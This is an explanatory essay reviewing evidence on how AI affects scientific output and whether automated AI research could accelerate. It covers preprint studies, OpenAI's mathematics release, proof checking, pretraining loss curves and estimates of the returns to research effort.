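In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the output of individual researchers, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). To learn what AI writing looks like, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed signs of AI help, then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI.

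The output of researchers who adopted AI rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The gains were largest, at up to 89 percent, for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and smaller, at 24 to 46 percent, for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI therefore probably saves people much of the work of writing in a second language. If so, some of the extra papers may report good research that would otherwise have been published later, and those papers add to what other scientists can use.

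Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified cause and effect. One difficulty is that the date of adoption depends on output. Suppose a biologist spends a year in the lab and then writes three papers in one spring with help from AI. Her adoption date is the date of the first paper, so her output rises after adoption, even if she would have finished all three that spring without AI. Comparing her with similar authors removes some of this bias but probably not all.

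They also found that among papers written without AI help, those in more complex prose (longer sentences and words) were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted papers, those in more complex prose were less likely to have done so. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the papers submitted to ICLR in 2024.

This is good evidence that editors can no longer use polished prose to recognise careful work. It is weaker evidence that the research itself was poor, because reviewers may mark a paper down for sounding like a chatbot. The study also doesn't measure how much an average AI-assisted paper contributes, so a researcher who published 50% more papers may have discovered 50% more or no more than before.

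The results on reading were more encouraging. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who came from Bing with those who came from Google. After the change, Bing's users opened books 26 percent more often, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who adopted AI also cited works that were about four and a half months newer on average. If the main danger of a large literature is that everyone relies on the same classics, as Chu and Evans argue, AI search may reduce it.

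### Research that uses AI covers fewer topics

One large study that seems to contradict this concerns a different use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) examines AI as a research method, for example a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise such research from titles and abstracts, and applied it to 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the methods include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901.

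Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier. Much of this difference may come from which scientists use AI, since people who publish more have more chances to use it at least once. If AI were used in a random 0.75 percent of papers, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 percent chance of having used it, compared with 2 percent for a scientist with three. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish the cause.

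Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that places papers with similar content close together in a space of 768 dimensions. In equal samples of papers with and without AI, the AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent smaller. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which Hao and colleagues interpret as many people working separately on the same popular problems. AI research concentrated on subjects with plenty of data.

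The measurement compares two groups of papers and doesn't follow science as a whole over time, so it doesn't show the contraction in topics studied that their abstract describes. If a field produces 1,000 papers on many topics and then adds 100 AI papers on a few of them, it covers at least as many topics as before. The field narrows only if researchers abandon other topics to use AI. This is plausible, but testing it would require following what the same researchers studied before and after they started using AI.

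The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured by diameter or volume. The 4.63 percent figure is for diameter. A three-dimensional ball with a diameter 4.63 percent smaller has 13 percent less volume, and the difference grows with more dimensions. The direction of the result is more reliable, since it was the same in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

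### The argument that AI could slow science

In the 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor explain how AI could worsen the production-progress paradox, in which output rises while progress slows. They say that using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. More cars reach the tollbooth, but no more get through. In science, the tollbooth is the work of checking results, making sense of them and deciding which deserve attention.

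Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that AI will let scientists make better predictions without better theories. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to their model. AI could have improved those predictions further and given the astronomers less reason to look for the right theory. A more immediate worry is that many scientists who use machine learning test their models on data that overlap with the training data, which makes the models look better than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor had already collected hundreds of affected papers from many fields.

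The arXiv and ScholarOne figures fit the tollbooth comparison very well, since submissions are growing faster than moderators and editors can handle them. But a longer queue slows science only if good papers get lost or delayed in it, or if reading weak papers takes time from better work. Dietterich's account of delays is evidence that this happens at arXiv, though nobody has yet shown that important results are spreading more slowly because of it.

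Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could also review papers by checking claims and looking for inconsistent methods. They also found that AI helps readers find less obvious work. Avasthi argues that the existing checks were designed for a slower kind of science and should change. Both are right that the capacity to check research need not stay fixed. They are less convincing about experiments, because software can detect that a paper's numbers don't add up but can't verify that the laboratory recorded them honestly.

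The worry about prediction without theory is harder to test. A successful prediction can make researchers stop looking for an explanation, but it can also give them something to explain. For example, a biologist with an accurate model of protein shapes can search it for regularities that nobody had noticed. Whether researchers go on to look for explanations depends on what journals and funders reward, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want changes to institutions as much as to technology.

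### OpenAI's mathematics release

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can add a great deal of knowledge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts report solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems.

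Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026) reports that the company also corrected 14 others. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, a low error rate for new mathematics, but a day is too short for anyone to read all 722. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, found that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with such proofs.

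| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Problems that the model tried | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts posted | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after the withdrawals | 719 |
| Problems solved or advanced | 372 |
| Manuscripts with computer-checkable proofs | about 325 |

The release's 722 manuscripts equal less than 2 percent of what arXiv received the month before, so they would hardly be visible on a chart of the literature. Under arXiv's new cap, one person would need 30 years to post them all. The model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems and wrote nearly two manuscripts for each, so counting problems instead of manuscripts roughly halves the output. Its success rate of about 9 percent is more impressive than it sounds because mathematicians had not solved these problems.

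All these counts give each result equal weight, but the results are very unequal. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which was one of the central open problems in theoretical computer science. It concerns problems that computers can solve approximately but, as far as anyone knows, can't solve exactly in a reasonable time. Suppose a city wants to watch every street by placing cameras at as few junctions as possible. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the minimum is essentially as hard as finding the exact answer.

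For two decades, researchers had proved results of this form by assuming that the conjecture was true. Its proof turned them all into theorems, so one manuscript increased the knowledge in many older papers. But the conjecture is only one of the 372 problems in the count, or 0.3 percent. In *The Mathocalypse*, an October 2026 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. The model also solved another long-standing problem by proving that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

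The knowledge quantification index is based on citations, so on the day of the release it would have scored the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the same as the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, since nobody had cited any of them yet. Experts recognised the difference within days because they knew what depended on the conjecture.

The release therefore rules out the view that AI produces only papers. It gives less information about research productivity, because measuring that also requires a measure of effort. The 372 results would imply very different productivity if each had used an hour of computing rather than a data centre's output for a month. People had also already stated the problems on the list clearly, and finding a good problem is a large part of mathematical research.

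### What a proof checker can and can't settle

The computer-checkable proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step is missing or wrong, the program rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, how well the text reads or whether the author understands it.

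This removes much of the bottleneck in checking manuscripts. Suppose an expert needs a week to check one by hand. Checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years, while a computer can run the code for the roughly 325 that include it in far less time. For those manuscripts, AI has reduced the work of checking as well as writing. For the other 55 percent, mathematicians still have to read the arguments or wait for someone to translate them into code.

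Experimental science has nothing like this. The claims in a paper on a new drug depend on what happened to particular patients, which the text can only report. Another group can repeat the trial, but that takes months or years and a lot of money, and a different result may come from differences in the patients. AI can write up a trial in an afternoon, but it doesn't make repeating the trial any faster. The same increase in papers can therefore mean rapid growth of knowledge in mathematics but a growing number of unchecked claims in medicine.

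Even in mathematics, a checked proof shows only that the theorem written in the code is true. Someone still has to confirm that the code expresses the problem mathematicians care about. In Lean's standard library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and conventions like this can make a carelessly written statement easy to prove. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but it requires a person who knows the subject.

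Lean also doesn't measure a theorem's importance. It would accept a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in the same way as a proof that 17 is prime. An AI system could generate millions of correct theorems that nobody has a use for, and a count of checked proofs would then have the same weakness as a count of papers. Mathematicians judge a theorem partly by how many other questions it helps answer, which may take years to become clear.

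A proof can convince everyone that a statement is true without improving their understanding or giving them an idea they can use elsewhere. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI call the release "the beginning, not the completion". Some researchers also object that the model is closed. Outsiders can check a proof without it, but they can't repeat the attempt on the 4,000 problems or study why the model failed on most of them.

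How much this matters depends on who does the next research. Human mathematicians need to understand the new construction in the Unique Games proof before they can adapt it to other problems. An AI system may be able to reuse it immediately, in which case mathematical knowledge could, for some time, grow faster than people can learn it.

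## Does AI research itself show diminishing returns?

An AI system's ability to reuse new ideas immediately has its greatest effect in AI research, where a new idea may improve the system itself. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. AI is a better field than most for studying this question because it has an enormous literature and its developers also test their systems' performance. In late 2026, the literature seemed to show that the field was running out of ideas, while one closely watched measure of performance was improving several times faster than before.

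### Fewer new ideas after each breakthrough

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. It measured how widely researchers spread their attention by taking ten distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculating how unevenly the field used them each year. The measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the uses. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Within eight years it had risen to 0.33.

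Over those eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent. Researchers in the full dataset switched between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54 percent of those switches were into AI. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a five-point scale, perhaps because newcomers had joined the reviewer pool or because conferences struggled to match papers with experts.

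The growth of the literature alone probably doesn't explain the narrowing, since the coefficient had stayed flat through 27 years of growth. But the coefficient covers all of computer science, and as AI's share of the papers grows, AI vocabulary becomes more common even if AI researchers' interests are as varied as ever. Calculating the coefficient for AI papers alone would show how far AI research has narrowed.

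Lu and colleagues also tracked the birth and death of ideas, treating each noun in the abstracts as one idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next. It counts as dead after three years without meeting that test. The share of new nouns jumped after 2012, when the image recognition system AlexNet started the boom in deep learning, and again after 2017, but declined after each jump.

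The number of nouns in use followed a similar cycle. After each breakthrough, it climbed towards a higher ceiling than before, then dropped below it, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the Transformer. In research on large language models since 2022, the number has started to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data to be sure. The final year is also the least reliable, because a noun that caught on in 2025 can't pass the test until someone counts the 2026 papers.

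Lu and colleagues' explanation is that a successful approach draws researchers away from its rivals, and the next breakthrough may need ideas from those rivals. In the fishing-out effect, difficulty depends only on which ideas remain, but here it also depends on how differently the researchers think. If they are right, a million copies of one AI system would greatly increase research effort but might add little to the variety of approaches.

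An earlier forum post, *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for signs of the burden of knowledge in 5,186 papers from long-standing AI journals and conferences and 1,422 well-cited preprints. The average numbers of coauthors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. A commenter replied that graduate students now have to write more papers and that collaborating is one way to do it. The author conceded that cultural explanations were possible. Reference lists have grown across science, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular.

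### A sudden drop in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as a loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had excluded from their training data.

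*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two connected straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between fell by 2 percent a year before the change and by 14 percent a year after it.

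Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes several doubts about the data. The test sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some early progress and make the later acceleration look larger. But the change came well before 2026, so it can't have caused the break.

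A more basic limitation is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

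The loss is therefore a poor measure of progress before 2026. It hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. It may also exaggerate progress since then. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Until someone confirms this, the sevenfold figure describes pretraining at one company, not the pace of AI progress.

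### How both findings can be true

The two records barely overlap. Lu and colleagues' papers end in 2025, and the loss began to fall quickly in February 2026. The loss fell slowly during the years that both cover. This is weak evidence that researchers were running out of improvements, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, and neither record captures that progress well.

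Much of the relevant research also never reaches the literature. A company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret. Pachocki writes that publishing even the loss figures required some thought, because they showed competitors where OpenAI stood. A database of abstracts can therefore miss the improvements that matter most at the frontier, even if it covers academic computer science completely.

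Other improvements appear in papers but introduce no new words. For example, two of the field's easiest gains came from deleting duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Both made training much more efficient, and both could be described with nouns that computer scientists had used for decades. Lu and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted noun phrases. Counting phrases can detect new combinations of old words, but a better setting for an existing method may not need a new phrase either.

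More computing power can also reduce the loss without any new idea, because a larger model trained on more data predicts text better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and could then use the accumulated research and computing power all at once. This explains both the flat years and the sudden drop, whereas help from AI would explain only the drop. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

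Concentration may even speed up progress. If most researchers work on the best available approach, they will probably improve it faster than if they were spread across ten. Lu and colleagues accept that convergence can be efficient, but they worry about what will remain for the next approach to build on. A field could therefore lose variety for years while its performance improved at an accelerating rate, and the harm would become visible only when the current approach stopped improving.

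### How researchers estimate r

A forecast of automated research requires a measure of progress that can be converted into research labour, and neither nouns nor loss can be converted directly. Researchers therefore estimate the returns to research effort, r, from software efficiency. They divide the rate at which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by the growth rate of research effort, as in the calculation for computer chips. Progress can accelerate if r exceeds 1.

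For example, suppose efficiency doubles every nine months. If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months, r is 12 ÷ 9, or 1.33. If the number of researchers doubles every six months, r is 0.67. The same efficiency gains therefore lead to opposite forecasts, depending on how fast the workforce grew.

Tadepalli collects the published estimates:

| Source | Area of research | Central estimate of r | Range |
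|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Several, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is mild evidence that AI software research could sustain an acceleration. But most of the ranges extend below 1. The highest central estimate is for language models, the most relevant area, and its range lies entirely above 1. That would be strong evidence if the range covered every source of error, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the measure of effort is wrong.

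The estimates all imply that AI research gets harder. Even when r is 1.07, researchers must almost double their cumulative effort for each doubling of efficiency.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's own estimate shows how much the result depends on the choice of data. He puts the growth of efficiency at 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, so the same computers can do about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before. He measures research effort by the number of employees at leading AI companies, which has grown by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, since late 2022. Dividing efficiency growth by employee growth gives a ratio of 1.07.

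The figure of 0.92 pools four estimates of efficiency growth. Dividing each of them by the same growth in effort gives the last column of the table:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly growth (natural log) | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed science test score | 1.17 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
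| Computation to reach a fixed score in image recognition | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the size of the model | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate measures the right thing, because the cost of running a model determines how many automated researchers a company can have. It comes from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. But it covers few models over a short period, and its 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from a 1.5-fold to a 6.8-fold gain per year.

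The last estimate is so low because researchers led by Hans Gundlach separated improvements that help more as training runs get larger from those that don't. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from the first kind. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed. If companies could no longer enlarge their training runs, they might not be able to repeat much of the gain that made past progress look so fast.

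Tadepalli also points out that the figures cover different periods. Most of the growth in staff has come since late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the estimate for training language models uses data from 2012 to 2023. If the workforce grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing those years' efficiency gains by recent workforce growth makes r too low.

The second condition in Tadepalli's model concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do. Nobody has published a list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he infers the share from METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models complete half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days.

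He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He also assumes that the hours of work in AI research are spread across short and long tasks as they are in METR's set of 96 test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If they do 40 percent of the work now, one doubling reduces that to 16 percent and a second to about 6 percent.

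He credits 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. This gives a ratio of 3.45 for this condition, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the ratio again has to exceed 1. The central figure is probably too optimistic, because METR could include only tasks that it could time and score. Choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon but be harder to automate than a week of programming.

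To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges he considered reasonable and chose to span the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of the sets and the automation condition in 85 percent. Both held in 49 percent, the figure given earlier for a software intelligence explosion. He stresses that this share of draws is not the probability of such an explosion. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share.

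His findings about the sources of uncertainty are more useful. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

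### The effect of growing computing power

These estimates of r attribute progress to researchers, but the researchers also had more computing power for their experiments every year. If the added computing power caused some of the progress, a larger workforce with the same computers would achieve less than the estimates imply.

A formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed gives an idea of how much this could matter. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, it makes the pace of software progress proportional to

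labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose efficiency and staff grow at Tadepalli's rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and research computing grows fourfold a year, an invented figure equal to 1.39 in natural logarithms. Combined effort then grows by 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.39 = 1.10 a year, and each doubling of it yields 0.92 ÷ 1.10 = 0.84 doublings of efficiency. If research computing stops growing, each doubling of labour adds only 0.55 of a doubling of combined effort, so r for labour alone is 0.55 × 0.84 = 0.46. In this example, counting computing as an input puts AI far below the threshold it had seemed to be just above.

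Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can partly replace computing, for instance when researchers choose experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. The formula sets this elasticity to exactly 1. If it is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing. If it is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many automated researchers there are.

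In the second case, progress could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The data consist of 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is 2.58, which means that one can readily replace the other.

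The second version counts experiments close to the size of the leading AI models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because the AI models grew faster than computing prices fell. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

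Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide. They had only one figure for how a company divides its computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to all four companies in every year. This affects the second version most, because making research computing a fixed fraction of training computing in effect puts training computing on both sides of the regression, which probably pushes the elasticity towards zero. The first version has better data but does not account for the possibility that larger models require larger experiments.

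GovAI also considers the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models. But they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and AI might help them do it better, so the answer could change as research methods improve.

### What the laboratories observe

METR's investigation of Anthropic comes closest to a direct observation of automated AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI.

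The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That conclusion bears directly on r, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

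Doubling the pace of progress may have taken a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large, without having seen the redacted evidence:

1. Progress comes from better software and more training computing. If training computing doesn't grow any faster, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
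2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The agreement with Cotra's figure is suggestive, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. If both estimates are roughly right, AI research already has steeply diminishing returns to labour, since ten times the labour only doubles the pace.

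This doesn't show that r is below 1. A tenfold increase in labour would speed up research whether r was 0.8 or 1.5. Afterwards, the new pace would fade if r was below 1 and nothing else was growing, but would keep rising if r was above 1. A single observed doubling isn't enough to tell which is happening, particularly while AI is still taking over tasks from people and companies are still adding computers.

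Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but if research computing grows by the same factor as labour, each only has to double. When Tadepalli allows for such an increase in computing, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80 percent to less than half. METR's finding about training computing doesn't rule out this increase, because experiments use computing too. But Tadepalli infers it from the company's incentives, so Anthropic's computing figures could prove him wrong.

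A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, gives a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve faster until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

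Epoch AI found evidence for the earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. AI systems in 2024 were too weak to have done much of the research, so the pace can double without automation. METR thinks that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration only now. If the acceleration came from a one-off gain, Anthropic would stay at its new pace, while growing help from AI should raise the pace further.

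In a statement quoted by GovAI, Google says that AI plays a part in almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation, though how large a part depends on the task. AI could be used this widely while research hardly speeds up. When AI writes code almost instantly but a person has to guide nearly every change, the person's time limits the pace, as in Tadepalli's second condition. GovAI also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

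### The data that would settle r

The most valuable missing figure is how fast the best models are becoming more efficient. Companies could measure this by running each new model on the same research tasks and recording how much computation it needs to reach a fixed standard. Prices are a poor substitute because they also reflect competition and hardware costs.

Distinguishing an r of 0.9 from an r of 1.1 would require much more precise measurements than the current ones. If the natural log of effort grows by 0.86 a year, those values correspond to efficiency gains of about 2.2-fold and 2.6-fold a year. The best existing estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a 1.5-fold gain from a 6.8-fold one.

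Research effort needs to be recorded just as carefully over the same months. Counting employees was a reasonable measure when people did all the work, but it now misses the labour AI supplies. GovAI calls for data on how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With those figures, one could calculate how much each contributed to the growth in effort. GovAI suggests that companies report these figures to governments and independent auditors, which would make it easier to protect commercial secrets.

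Even complete records may not separate the effects of labour and computing, since companies tend to increase both at once. A company could separate them by randomly giving some research teams twice the usual computing power for experiments and others twice the usual AI labour, then comparing how much each group improved the efficiency of the same model. If additional AI labour helped very little without additional computing, r for a fixed stock of hardware would be low, even if the company's overall progress had been accelerating for years.
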